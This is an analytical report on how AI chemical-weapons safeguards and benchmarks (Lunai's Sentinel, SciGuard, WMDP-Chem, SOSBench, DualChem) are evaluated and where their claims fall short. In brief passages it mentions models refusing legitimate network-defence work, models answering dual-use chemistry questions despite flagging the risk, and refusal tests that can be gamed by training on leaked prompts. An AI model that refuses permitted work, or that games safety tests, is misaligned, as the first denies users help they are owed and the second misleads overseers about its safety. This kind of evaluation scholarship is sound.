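The January release has a section with the heading "Scientific Validation Powered by Massive Proprietary Data". It describes the data that went into the model and reports no validation results. Lunai Bioworks left out four things that an outsider would need:

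- It gave no error rates, either for missed hazards or for false alarms.
- It described no test set.
- It named no AI developer that uses Sentinel. A named customer could confirm that the filter runs in a real product, and might have tested it before buying.
- It named no outside tester.

The company also claimed that its private data "significantly" improve Sentinel's ability to detect unfamiliar toxic molecules. Comparing the model's results with and without those data could support this claim, but Lunai published no such comparison. Under the OECD principles, a model should also predict a defined effect, but Lunai's description of what Sentinel detects ends with "other hazardous mechanisms", which could cover almost any mechanism of harm.

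None of this is unusual in a press release, but the website is more awkward for Lunai Bioworks. In mid-April 2026, nearly three months after the announcement, the company still listed a safety layer for language models under "current work", which consisted of training a model on zebrafish data and then using it to flag or block dangerous outputs. It listed the benefits under "anticipated outcomes". On the same page, the company put its fish screening under "what we did" and "outcomes", so it did distinguish between finished and unfinished work.

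The page may have been out of date. At about the same time, the newest item on the Lunai Bioworks news page was from 23 January, four days before the Sentinel announcement, even though the company had issued other releases since. The company may also have deployed a first version of Sentinel while training a better one.

"Deployment" may also have meant something weaker than readers would assume. They would usually take it to mean that people had started to rely on the software. But the January release describes Sentinel as "designed to be embedded" in AI models and "designed to support" AI developers, government agencies and life-science platforms, which could describe a product that customers already have or one that is only ready for them. Lunai could settle this by naming one product in which Sentinel runs, or by having the customer confirm it if the contract is confidential.

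### What the accounts add

Lunai Bioworks sold shares to the public, so it had to file financial reports, which outsiders can compare with its announcements. In the first three months of 2026, when it announced Sentinel's deployment, the company reported $20,942 in service revenue and $15,946 in research and development spending. Over nine months, research spending was $86,226, down from $457,200 in the same period a year earlier. The figures are unaudited, and the income statement does not break down revenue by product.

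Research spending of about $16,000 in a quarter leaves little money for new laboratory work to confirm the model's predictions or for an outside evaluator. Low spending does not show that Sentinel fails, since BioSymetrics may have done most of the work before Lunai bought it, some salaries may appear under other headings, and training a classifier on existing data can be cheap.

The announcements may have been meant for investors. According to the same report, Lunai raised about $4.5 million that quarter by selling new shares on the market, more than 200 times its revenue from services. Investors are also less likely than an AI developer to ask for a false alarm rate.

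An AI developer that relies on Sentinel would also need the vendor to keep it up to date. According to a summary on Boardroom Alpha, a website that tracks public companies, Lunai Bioworks' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) reported that the company had furloughed staff in the United States and Canada to save cash while it looked for funding. The report was filed on 5 March and gives the event date as 27 February, a month after the deployment announcement. The April defence contract suggests that at least some work continued or resumed.

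On 22 October, Lunai Bioworks (2026) announced that it had received a letter from Nasdaq's listings department and intended to leave the exchange voluntarily and deregister its shares. Deregistration normally ends a company's duty to file quarterly and annual reports. These reports contain little about how well Sentinel works, but they are the best outside check on whether it has customers, because a company faces legal penalties for misstating its accounts. If Lunai stops filing them, outsiders will have to rely even more on its press releases.

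### The case for keeping the data private

Lunai has a reasonable argument for using private data. A filter trained only on public databases will tend to miss hazards absent from them, and these databases have gaps because laboratories test the chemicals that regulators or customers ask about. If BioSymetrics has tested neuroactive compounds that are missing from public databases, a model trained on the results may detect hazards that one trained only on public data would miss.

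Publishing such data could also help misusers. In October, Lunai Bioworks said that its model had flagged compounds with previously unidentified, potentially neurotoxic activity, and that it intended to follow up on them. A list of these compounds would be useful to toxicologists, but also to someone looking for a poison that no authority controls. A misuser with the full training data could also learn which kinds of molecules the filter had little data on. Lunai would therefore have good reasons to withhold the molecules even if it had no competitors.

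The company also has a commercial reason to withhold its data, since it told investors in September that exclusive data were an advantage. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive counts, but this hardly matters for verification because neither justifies withholding everything. Lunai could publish its false alarm rate, the number of compounds in its test set, its method for splitting the data and the name of any outside tester without revealing any molecules or releasing its fish data.

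Lunai said in October that it had built its neurotoxicity predictor into a dashboard where partners could check their own chemical structures. Partners can therefore get predictions without seeing any training data, and a partner with its own unpublished test results could compare them with the predictions. However, only Lunai decides who becomes a partner, and partners may have to keep their findings confidential.

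Restricting access to the dashboard also makes sense because a good toxicity predictor is dual-use whatever its maker intends, as the 2022 thought experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed. This applies to Sentinel even though Lunai said in January that it had built Sentinel only for prediction, screening and prevention, and contrasted it with chemistry tools that people could misuse to create harmful agents.

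The follow-up work Lunai described in October would provide the most direct support for its claim about unknown hazards. If the company recorded its predictions before testing the compounds in fish, the share that proved toxic would show whether the model can find dangers missing from the public record. Lunai could report that share without naming the compounds. An independent scientist would still have to confirm that the predictions came first and that the tests were sound.

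### SciGuard, a safeguard with a published test

Academic researchers took a more open approach with SciGuard, a safeguard for AI systems that answer chemistry questions. They described it in *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents*, published in the journal *AI for Science*. Nanowerk's *Agent safeguard shows AI can tackle chemistry without courting disaster* (2025) summarises the work for a general audience, using material from Songshan Lake Materials Laboratory in China.

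SciGuard is an AI agent that runs on top of another model without changing it. For each request, it considers what the user seems to want, consults guidelines and regulations, and looks up the chemicals in safety databases. It then decides whether to let the answer through. For example, it blocks a request for instructions on making a banned compound, but lets the model answer in detail about handling a laboratory solvent.

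The team also built a benchmark, SciMT, and released it openly. It includes harmful requests, attempts to get around the safeguard, ethical dilemmas and tests of ordinary chemical knowledge, so it covers both misuse that a safeguard fails to stop and legitimate science that it blocks. According to Nanowerk, SciGuard "consistently" refused dangerous requests and still gave accurate help with legitimate ones.

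"Consistently" is no more precise than the language in Lunai's releases, and the summary comes from an institution with an interest in good publicity. But sceptical readers can look beyond this summary, which they can't do with Lunai's claims. Other researchers can read the test questions and judge whether the harmless ones resemble what working chemists ask. They can also check how the team scored the answers and run SciMT on a rival safeguard to see which does better. If they think the test is too easy, they can cite particular questions, as critics of the 2018 toxicity model could cite particular figures.

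The published result is not independent, because the same team designed the safeguard and the test and may have overlooked the same problems in both. The SciMT questions are public, so they cannot serve as a holdout set for later products. The agent's decisions probably depend on the language model that runs it, so a result with one model may not hold after an upgrade.

SciGuard and Sentinel also address different parts of the problem. SciGuard relies heavily on existing records and rules, so it should work well for chemicals that toxicologists and regulators already know. Sentinel is marketed as able to judge molecules that have no record. A benchmark of questions and prompts cannot confirm or refute that claim. A public test that could would require publishing a list of molecules not yet publicly known to be hazardous, which nobody concerned about chemical weapons would want to do.

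## Public chemistry benchmarks and what a score shows

Three public chemistry benchmarks come up often in discussions of chemical misuse, and anyone can download and run them. WMDP-Chem tests a model's knowledge, SOSBench tests its refusals, and ChemSafetyBench tests some of both. Each reduces a model's behaviour to a few numbers that are easy to misread.

### A multiple-choice test of knowledge

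*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test meant to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and to help developers remove that knowledge from models. The chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, has 408 four-option questions on topics such as synthesis, procurement and purification. Experts wrote the questions and left out anything too sensitive to publish, so the test covers background and closely related knowledge.

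The score is the percentage of correct answers. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

*score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4*

A model that guesses at random gets about 25%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) traces the usual human baseline of 43.3% to two experts who worked without reference material. Correcting for guessing, they knew about 24% of the answers. This baseline is low, perhaps because chemistry is broad and each expert knows only part of it, and it comes from a very small sample.

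Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives recent scores for the company's new model, Beam, and other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. GLM-5.3 scored highest, Kimi K3 scored 77%, and Beam scored 62.4%, which corresponds to knowing about half of the answers. With only 408 questions, each score has a margin of error of four to five percentage points, so small gaps mean little. GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 by about five questions.

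The scoring method also affects the score. Reflection AI's software compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's choice, so a model could not refuse. Other testers let the model write a reply, and a cautious model may then decline some questions. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the score understates the model's knowledge.

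### Two tests that include refusals

*ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combines about 1,700 chemicals with 500 question templates to produce more than 30,000 prompts. Most of the chemicals came from official lists, including those of the Chemical Weapons Convention and American rules on hazardous cargo. The prompts ask about a chemical's properties, whether a particular use of it is acceptable, or how to make it. Questions about properties and uses have yes-or-no answers. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, graded responses to the questions about making a chemical for quality and safety, with help from a hazard database.

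The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models belong to the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. On properties and uses, none did much better than guessing. One small model, Vicuna, scored surprisingly well, but Han and colleagues concluded that it had probably benefited from a bias in its guesses. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases that it finds):

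*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A model can raise its F1 score on yes-or-no questions without using any chemistry. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half of the questions. A model that answers at random has a precision and recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5. A model that always answers "yes" has the same precision but a recall of 1, which raises its F1 to 0.67.

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether models refuse harmful requests. It has 500 prompts in each of six sciences: chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The team took terms from regulations and official standards, inserted them into templates for harmful requests, and had a language model write variations. They then ran the prompts on three small models and removed those that drew no harmful answer. This filtering makes the test harder than a random sample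 of harmful requests, so its scores do not estimate how often a product fails in ordinary use.

GPT-5 judged whether each response broke a usage policy. On the chemistry prompts, the violation rate was 12.2% for GPT-5, 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.1, 34.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.4% for DeepSeek-R1. All of these models date from August 2025 or earlier. It is awkward that GPT-5 graded its own responses, but the team chose it because it agreed with human graders more than the alternatives did. ChemDFM, a small model specialised in chemistry, broke the policy on 45.4% of the chemistry prompts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that further training on a scientific field can make a model less likely to refuse, which would be a risk for any vendor that adapts a general model for chemists.

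The chemistry part is narrower than its name suggests, because its templates concern explosives and fires. Its terms come from NFPA 704, an American standard that rates materials for firefighters and other emergency crews. The team selected substances with the highest ratings for flammability and instability, but did not use the standard's rating for danger to health. A high score therefore shows that a model declines requests about bombs, but is much weaker evidence about nerve agents or other poisons.

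SOSBench also contains only harmful prompts, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. ChemSafetyBench is a little better in this respect, since 26% of the chemicals in its synthesis task are harmless.

### High scores with opposite meanings

On WMDP-Chem, a high score means that a model knows more of the hazardous material. On a refusal test, it means that the model declines more of the harmful requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports both for the same 21 models and settings. These are some of its figures, as percentages:

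| Model | WMDP-Chem: correct answers (higher is riskier) | SOSBench chemistry: refusals (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.9 | 61.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 75.3 | 93.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 69.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.7 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 81.3 |

Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B score similarly low on chemistry knowledge, yet one refuses 31% of the harmful prompts and the other 81%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores far higher on knowledge than either and refuses more than both. A developer that published only knowledge scores or only refusal rates would leave out information a reader needs.

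Some reports combine the two kinds of score. For biology, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* averages the share of knowledge questions a model gets wrong with the share of harmful requests it refuses, and calls the result a safety score. That score rises if the model refuses more harmful requests or answers fewer knowledge questions correctly. These changes are not equivalent, because a user who gets past the refusals can still use any information the model can provide.

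Even on two tests that both measure refusal, the same model can score very differently. The same report also used 454 harmful chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, another public benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 29.5% of these, compared with 93.9% on SOSBench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4.2%, compared with 75.4%. The report treats the low figures as critical failures. They may be, but the models may also have classified many of the questions as ordinary toxicology. A reader would need to review the questions, with some knowledge of chemistry, to decide.

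### How two developers used WMDP-Chem

Reflection AI's biological section on Beam covers four knowledge tests, two tasks in which the model uses software tools, a refusal test from the nonprofit SecureBio, and a small trial with 20 novices. The chemical section reports one test, WMDP-Chem, and mentions a "relevant third-party assurance evaluation" without describing it.

Reflection AI writes that higher accuracy on the test "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability", and that the score does not measure the strength of the safeguards. By the same reasoning, a middling score cannot show that the capability is absent. The company nevertheless rates Beam's chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models.

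The score is reasonable evidence for that comparison, since Beam answered over 60 fewer questions correctly than GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download. But under a purely relative standard, where each new model only has to match the last few, the general level of capability can rise gradually without any single release failing.

Reflection AI goes further and says that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". WMDP-Chem cannot support this claim. Sensitive material was deliberately left out of the test, so it has no questions that would reveal knowledge above that level.

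Capability evidence matters more for an open-weight model than for a chatbot that requires an account. Once people run their own copies, the developer cannot filter their requests or ban them, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing. Reflection AI tested refusals in general and found that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reporting both rates is good practice, but they are averages over many kinds of harm, and Beam could do better or worse on chemistry.

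Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) assesses an open-weight model for writing code. Every test in its "Chemical & Biological" risk section except WMDP-Chem concerns biology. Two of the biology tests are private ones that Meta developed with outside experts on the laboratory work needed for dangerous biological agents, and they have no chemical counterpart. Code World Model scored 64.6% on WMDP-Chem, the lowest of the four models compared, and Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to increase chemical or biological risk.

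Like Reflection AI, Meta made a relative claim, and the result fits it. Meta also acknowledges that it focuses on biological agents and did not try retraining the model for harmful purposes. But one of the two catastrophic outcomes its tests are meant to inform is the spread of biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For chemical weapons, that judgement is based on little more than 408 multiple-choice questions.

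### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

The usual reason for putting biology first is that biological weapons could kill more people. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an essay in a newsletter on open-source intelligence, explains that a biological agent can reproduce and spread, which raises the maximum death toll. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists its own reasons, including cost, ease of concealment and the capacity to disrupt society, and says that it covers chemistry for completeness. Starting with the larger danger makes sense if a developer can run only a few specialised tests.

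The essay objects that chemical and biological risks can change independently. Chemical weapons differ from biological ones in their starting materials, supply chains and signs of production. A developer that sets one alarm level for both, and measures it with biology tests, might not notice a rise in chemical capability. The essay says that OpenAI's safety framework treats the two as a combined category and uses biological tests as the indicator. It also cites in support a March 2026 report by the OPCW, the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Its author has a reason to stress the gap, because the essay calls for a different kind of chemical benchmark that tests whether AI can help analysts detect a weapons programme.

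Judging roughly from published scores, a model that knows more hazardous biology usually knows more hazardous chemistry too. Across the 21 models and settings in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the correlation between scores on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP is about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. There are exceptions. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B are about one percentage point apart in biology but more than 11 apart in chemistry.

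Biology results are a much worse guide to how often a model refuses chemistry questions. GPT-4o refused 93.3% of SciKnowEval's harmful biology questions but only 10.4% of the chemistry ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 93.6% and 21.8%, respectively. On SOSBench, models often refused more of the chemistry prompts than the biology prompts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, refused 47.6% of the chemistry prompts and 12.8% of the biology prompts. Some of these differences may reflect how dangerous the questions in each set are. But a developer that tested refusals only on biology would have learned little about how its model handles chemical requests.

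The correlation between biology and chemistry knowledge is also limited to quiz questions. It does not show that a model which helps with laboratory work on viruses would help equally with chemical production, and the objection is mostly about such practical help. Evidence from chemistry is occasionally used to support claims about biology, too. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that hands-on experience is less of a barrier to biological weapons than many people assume, and one of their cases is a terrorist who taught himself the chemistry to make an explosive.

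### Leaked answers, tuning and saturation

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. A leaked knowledge test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which developers have little reason to want, but a leaked refusal test makes a model look safer than it is, because it may have learned to decline those particular prompts and not similar ones. Developers might even train on the prompts deliberately. Jiang and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as practical resources for improving models as well as for testing them. That is a sensible use, but a benchmark used to train a model no longer tests that model fairly.

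Reflection AI noted that its computer security tests ruled out memorised solutions because the vendor had never released the challenges, but its chemistry tests had no such protection.

A developer can also lower a model's knowledge score through "unlearning", which means adjusting a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge and keeps the rest. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new unlearning method on two small models. It uses documents supplied with WMDP as the material to forget, and measures success by how far the models' WMDP scores fall in biology and computer security. Compared with an earlier method, the new one lowered those scores more, and the models scored slightly higher on a general knowledge test. This is a legitimate way to compare methods. But if a vendor did the same and cited its low WMDP-Chem score as evidence of safety, an outsider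 could not tell whether the model had lost hazardous chemistry knowledge in general or mainly the knowledge the test covers.

WMDP-Chem also no longer distinguishes between models as well as it once might have. Every model in the July 2025 comparison beat the expert baseline, including ones small enough to run on a good laptop, so using that baseline as an alarm threshold would flag all of them. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, reported in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that WMDP-Chem scores had risen only slightly over a year and varied little. The best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison of November 2026 scored 78.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 79.4% in July 2025. The two reports used different scoring methods and mostly different models, so the similar scores don't prove that progress has stopped, but they do suggest that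 a test from early 2024 now provides little information about what the newest models can do.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests that AI companies use for biological risk and found that most public ones had saturated quickly. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. They consider a low score on such a test a good sign but a high score ambiguous, because the test leaves out so much of what a real attempt would involve. Brent and McKelvey are less comfortable with low scores, warning that inadequate benchmarks can create a false sense of security. These positions can be reconciled, since a low score is reassuring if the tester tried hard to bring out what the model knows and nobody had tuned the model to the test. A published percentage alone does not show whether either condition held.

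Newer benchmarks try to measure harm more finely. *SciHazard* (2026) has 3,000 questions in 12 fields and breaks harm down into components, while SOSBench gives a yes-or-no verdict. The breakdown might distinguish vague answers from useful ones, but it won't stop the questions from leaking.

### Why repeatable results are worth having

Despite these faults, a public benchmark lets outsiders check a company's reported score. Someone who doubts Beam's 62.4% can download the model and the 408 questions, run the same free software and compare the results. Ho and Berg add that benchmarks are the only tests whose results readers can easily compare across companies and over time. They found that, except on the saturated public benchmarks, people rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's test.

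Repeating a test also exposes choices that a single report would hide. Jiang and colleagues and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* both report results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on SOSBench's chemistry prompts. Their GPT-4o results are close, with Jiang and colleagues reporting harmful answers to 25.4% of the prompts and the second paper reporting refusals to 76.4%. Their DeepSeek-R1 results conflict. Jiang and colleagues report harmful answers to 83.4% of the prompts, but the second paper reports refusals to 61%, which would leave at most 39% for harmful answers.

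Several differences could explain the gap. The second report names a May 2025 version of the model, whereas the first gives no version. The second lists 600 chemistry prompts and the first 500, so they probably used different editions of the test. Jiang and colleagues also counted reasoning displayed in the response, at least for commercial models, and this reasoning may include information that the final answer omits. Their paper also gives DeepSeek-R1's rate of harmful answers across all six sciences as 84.9% in the abstract but 79.1% in the conclusion. Readers can find and question these differences because the prompts and both sets of results are public.

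Public benchmarks help less with commercial chatbots, because outsiders usually have to run the questions with refusals and filters in place and may lose their accounts before they finish.

Keeping a test private makes leaks and tuning much less likely, but it also prevents readers from checking the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its own chemistry and biology questions and has not released them. According to AISI's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts score 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. Under a heading that claims models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in both subjects, the report makes that claim only for biology and describes chemistry as "fast catching up". Readers can't run the questions to find out which is closer to the truth.

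## DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the US government

DualChem is a benchmark of chemistry questions that either an honest researcher or someone intending misuse might ask. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers, published it on 28 October 2026. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale signed in February 2025 with the US government's centre for AI standards, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

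DualChem covers questions where the harm depends on who is asking. WMDP-Chem measures only what a model knows, and SOSBench measures only whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests.

### The questions and the scores

Writing for Scale in *Introducing DualChem*, Sehwag (2026) says that chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and that PhD-level reviewers checked them before Scale included them. The topics include molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. Sehwag argues that synthetic or openly hostile prompts can fail to capture how people really ask about chemistry. This is a fair criticism of SOSBench and ChemSafetyBench, which both use prompts built from templates, because a careful misuser would probably try to sound like a student.

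Scale tested more than 30 models on the questions. On average they got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%. These scores measure capability, since they count correct chemistry answers, although Sehwag contrasts DualChem with benchmarks of general capability. The evidence about safeguards comes from separate results on whether models recognised a risk and what they then did.

### How much a gap between models means

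A model's score would change somewhat if Scale had written a different 600 questions of the same kind. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

With *p* at 0.67 and *n* at 600, the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the best model would probably score between 63% and 71% on a much larger set of similar questions. For a model that scores 50%, the margin is 4 points.

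Comparing two models is a little different because both answer the same questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. Only those that one model alone gets right count, and the lead of one model over the other, in questions, has a margin of roughly

*1.96 × √(number of questions that only one model got right)*

Suppose one model scores 67% and another 64%, a lead of 18 questions. If their results differ on 90 questions, the margin of error is about 19 questions, so the lead could just barely be due to chance. If they differ on 180, the margin of error is 26, and the lead is even weaker evidence that the first model is better.

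A ranking of 30 models contains 435 pairs. If all 30 were equally good, about 22 pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 95% standard. The top score needs particular caution because the highest of 30 scores often reflects some luck as well as ability.

Results for a single topic are even less precise. If Scale had divided the questions evenly among the five topics that Sehwag names, each would have 120 questions, and a score of 67% on one topic would have a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points. If a developer advertised its model's low score on synthesis questions, for example, that score might be low only by chance.

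The formula also assumes the questions are unrelated. If they came in groups of five about the same procedure, with a modest correlation of 0.2 between a model's results within each group, the margin on the best score would grow from 3.8 points to about 5. Grading mistakes would add further error. Sehwag writes that models gave "substantive answers", which suggests free text that someone has to judge right or wrong.

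The broad result still holds, because the 17-point gap between the average model and the best one is far too large for sampling error to explain.

### Chemistry graduates with and without AI

Scale also found that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry raised their score on dual-use chemistry tasks from about 32% to about 48% with help from a language model. Sehwag calls this "a meaningful capability gap with potential real-world implications".

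The 16-point gain is hard to interpret because Sehwag does not give the number of participants or the conditions that produced the lower score. The number of participants matters because scores vary between people as well as between questions. Suppose Scale compared two separate groups and individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. With 100 people in each group, the gain would be 16 points, give or take 4. With ten in each, it would be 16 points, give or take 13, so the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to a near doubling of the score.

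The comparison group matters because people without AI still have search engines and textbooks. If the unaided participants worked from memory, any search engine might have provided some of the 16-point gain. If the same people took the test twice, some of the gain may come from practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, an earlier study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues from Scale and elsewhere, defined uplift as doing better than with internet resources alone. It compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and gave a 95% interval for the result.

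DualChem's study still improves on some developers' assessments. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic used expert red teams but relied on qualitative judgement, with no control groups, randomisation or preset statistical thresholds. DualChem's study produced scores with and without AI, which another team could try to reproduce. The framework also requires studies to set a minimum and a maximum level of education or experience for participants. Scale's bachelor's degree requirement sets a minimum, but Sehwag mentions no maximum, such as a limit on years of laboratory work.

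Chemistry graduates also differ from the novices tested in many safety assessments. They can spot some of a model's mistakes and understand a technical answer, so they may get more out of the same model. But they also start with more knowledge, which leaves less for the model to add. The study therefore provides little basis for estimating how much a complete beginner would gain.

The assisted participants scored about the same as the average model did on its own, and well below the best one. Sehwag doesn't name the model they used. If their tasks resembled the 600 questions, they may have mostly copied answers from an average model, or used a strong one badly. In the second case, the 16 points would understate what a more skilled user could get from the same product.

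Even a precise figure would not directly measure danger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk, and chemistry has a similar gap. If a project needs ten right answers in a row, with one attempt at each, someone who is right 32% of the time completes it about once in 89,000 tries, and someone who is right 48% of the time about once in 1,500. The AI makes success nearly 60 times as likely, though still very unlikely. If people can instead notice each wrong answer and try again until they get it right, both eventually finish, and the AI saves about a third of the attempts. The same 16-point increase can therefore mean a huge relative gain in the chance of success or a moderate saving of time, depending on how real projects fail.

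The government is still working out how to run such studies. Four weeks after DualChem came out, CAISSI asked for public comment on draft guidance, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's current term for AI.

### Models that see the risk and answer anyway

Scale found that models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but in most cases gave a substantive answer anyway. Sehwag reports that recognising a risk was only weakly connected to refusing.

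A plain refusal count cannot detect this. Take two imaginary models that each flag 400 of the 600 questions as dual-use and refuse 60:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged questions refused | 60 of 400 (15%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Other questions refused | 0 of 200 (0%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All questions refused | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

Models A and B would get the same score on a refusal test, but Model A refuses only questions it classifies as risky, while Model B is just as likely to refuse those it classifies as harmless. Something else, such as an alarming word, may trigger Model B's refusals. Scale's finding suggests that real models behave more like Model B than a developer would want.

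The distinction also affects what a developer should fix. More training on chemical risk would help a model that fails to recognise dangerous questions, but not one that recognises the danger and answers anyway. In the second case, the developer would have to change how the model responds when it recognises danger, or leave the decision to another safeguard.

The connection between a model's flags and its refusals could also look weak because the model flagged nearly every question. Scale's experts wrote all 600 questions to be ambiguous, so flagging that many would be reasonable. If a model flagged 590, only ten would be left for comparison, and almost any pattern of refusals would look unrelated to the flags. Models may also flag more questions when a tester asks them directly about dual use than when they are answering a chemist. The share of questions each model flagged and the wording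 of the request would show how much these explanations matter.

A model may also be right to answer. Sehwag's example of a legitimate user is a graduate student troubleshooting an experiment, and most people who ask such questions are probably more like that student than like a poisoner. A model that refused all 600 questions would be useless to chemists. Sehwag acknowledges that agencies would have to weigh stronger safeguards against the loss of beneficial uses. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, made a similar complaint about computer security in a March 2026 analysis of models that refused legitimate work by people defending networks.

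DualChem therefore has no ideal refusal rate. Answering 90% of the questions might be reckless, or it might reflect sensible allowances for users. The right rate also depends on the rest of the product. A vendor could let the model help with an ambiguous question but flag it to account monitoring, which would detect the same user asking 20 more. A test that scores each answer separately would count this as answering despite the risk, even if the product as a whole handled it well. This is consistent with Sehwag's conclusion that refusals alone may be insufficient, which applies to tests of refusals as much as to refusals as a safeguard.

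### Rating how serious a question is

A vendor could let models answer mildly sensitive questions and refuse seriously dangerous ones if the models could distinguish between them. Scale tested this by giving models examples that experts had labelled benign or harmful, then asking them to score the severity of dual-use scenarios. The scores agreed only weakly with human judgements and varied a good deal from case to case.

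A model's poor sense of severity is a bigger problem for safeguards than its tendency to answer. A developer can fairly easily train a model to refuse at a lower level of suspicion, but if the model judges severity poorly, it will refuse more harmless questions along with the harmful ones and get little better at separating them.

Sehwag goes further and concludes that models can flag "surface-level sensitivity" without being able to reason about what makes a question dual-use. That may be true, but agreement could also be poor because experts in different branches of chemistry disagree about severity, in which case no model could match all of them. A fair test would compare how closely the model agrees with an expert to how closely two experts agree with each other, but Sehwag reports neither figure.

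### How independent is the test?

Sehwag describes a limited government role in DualChem, although the government's involvement makes the test look more official than a company's own benchmark. CAISSI and other government experts informed the test's scope and how Scale categorised the questions. Nothing in this description suggests that they ran the models, graded the answers or approved the findings. FedScoop's headline, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), accurately describes Scale as the publisher and the government as a partner.

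Advice on scope is still useful, because officials who work on chemical weapons may know which kinds of question deserve attention, and an AI company could not easily learn this elsewhere. They can also warn against including something too dangerous to publish. US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities, but not money, to a research agreement of this kind, so CAISSI was not a paying client that might have wanted a particular result.

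Scale has published the models' results and described its method in a paper, *DualChem: Measuring LLM Uplift and Dual-Use Risk Awareness in Chemistry*. Sehwag's announcement does not mention releasing the 600 questions. Withholding them would guard against leaks, but outsiders would have to trust Scale's grading and could not check whether a question labelled "dual-use" is actually routine. A government partner could in principle rerun part of a private test and publish the result, which would be more useful to a sceptic than advice on the test's categories.

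Scale's business is the harder problem because the company sells developers training data and builds the simulated environments in which AI agents practise tasks, but also tests the finished models. Even if no one intends to cheat, a developer that buys chemistry data from Scale might do well on DualChem partly because the same experts, or experts who think alike, wrote both the data and the test.

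In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale could therefore hardly count as an independent evaluator of Meta's models, although a minority stake is not the same as control and Sehwag's summary does not single out any company's models for praise or blame. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, whether Scale counts as independent of other developers would depend on how much they buy from it.

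These interests don't all favour lenient results. Scale may be reluctant to embarrass a customer, but it also sells testing to governments, and worrying findings give them a reason to buy more. Scale also has a reputation to protect, because developers would have less reason to rely on its tests if they suspected it of favouring a shareholder. Scale Labs says OpenAI now recommends one of its coding benchmarks in place of an older one.

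Scale helped to make WMDP-Chem as well as DualChem. Scale Labs lists the paper that introduced WMDP on its publications page, and Wang is one of the paper's authors. Results on the two tests are therefore not independent assessments of a model, although the tests may measure different things.

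## Outside reviews of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk findings

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes two main claims about chemical and biological weapons. It accepts that its strongest models could help people with basic technical training make weapons that already exist, but says its safeguards keep this risk low. It also says none of its models can yet replace the rare experts who could develop new weapons. Testing these claims requires a safeguard evaluation for the first and a capability evaluation for the second. Outsiders have mostly had to judge both from what Anthropic publishes.

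### Known weapons and novel ones

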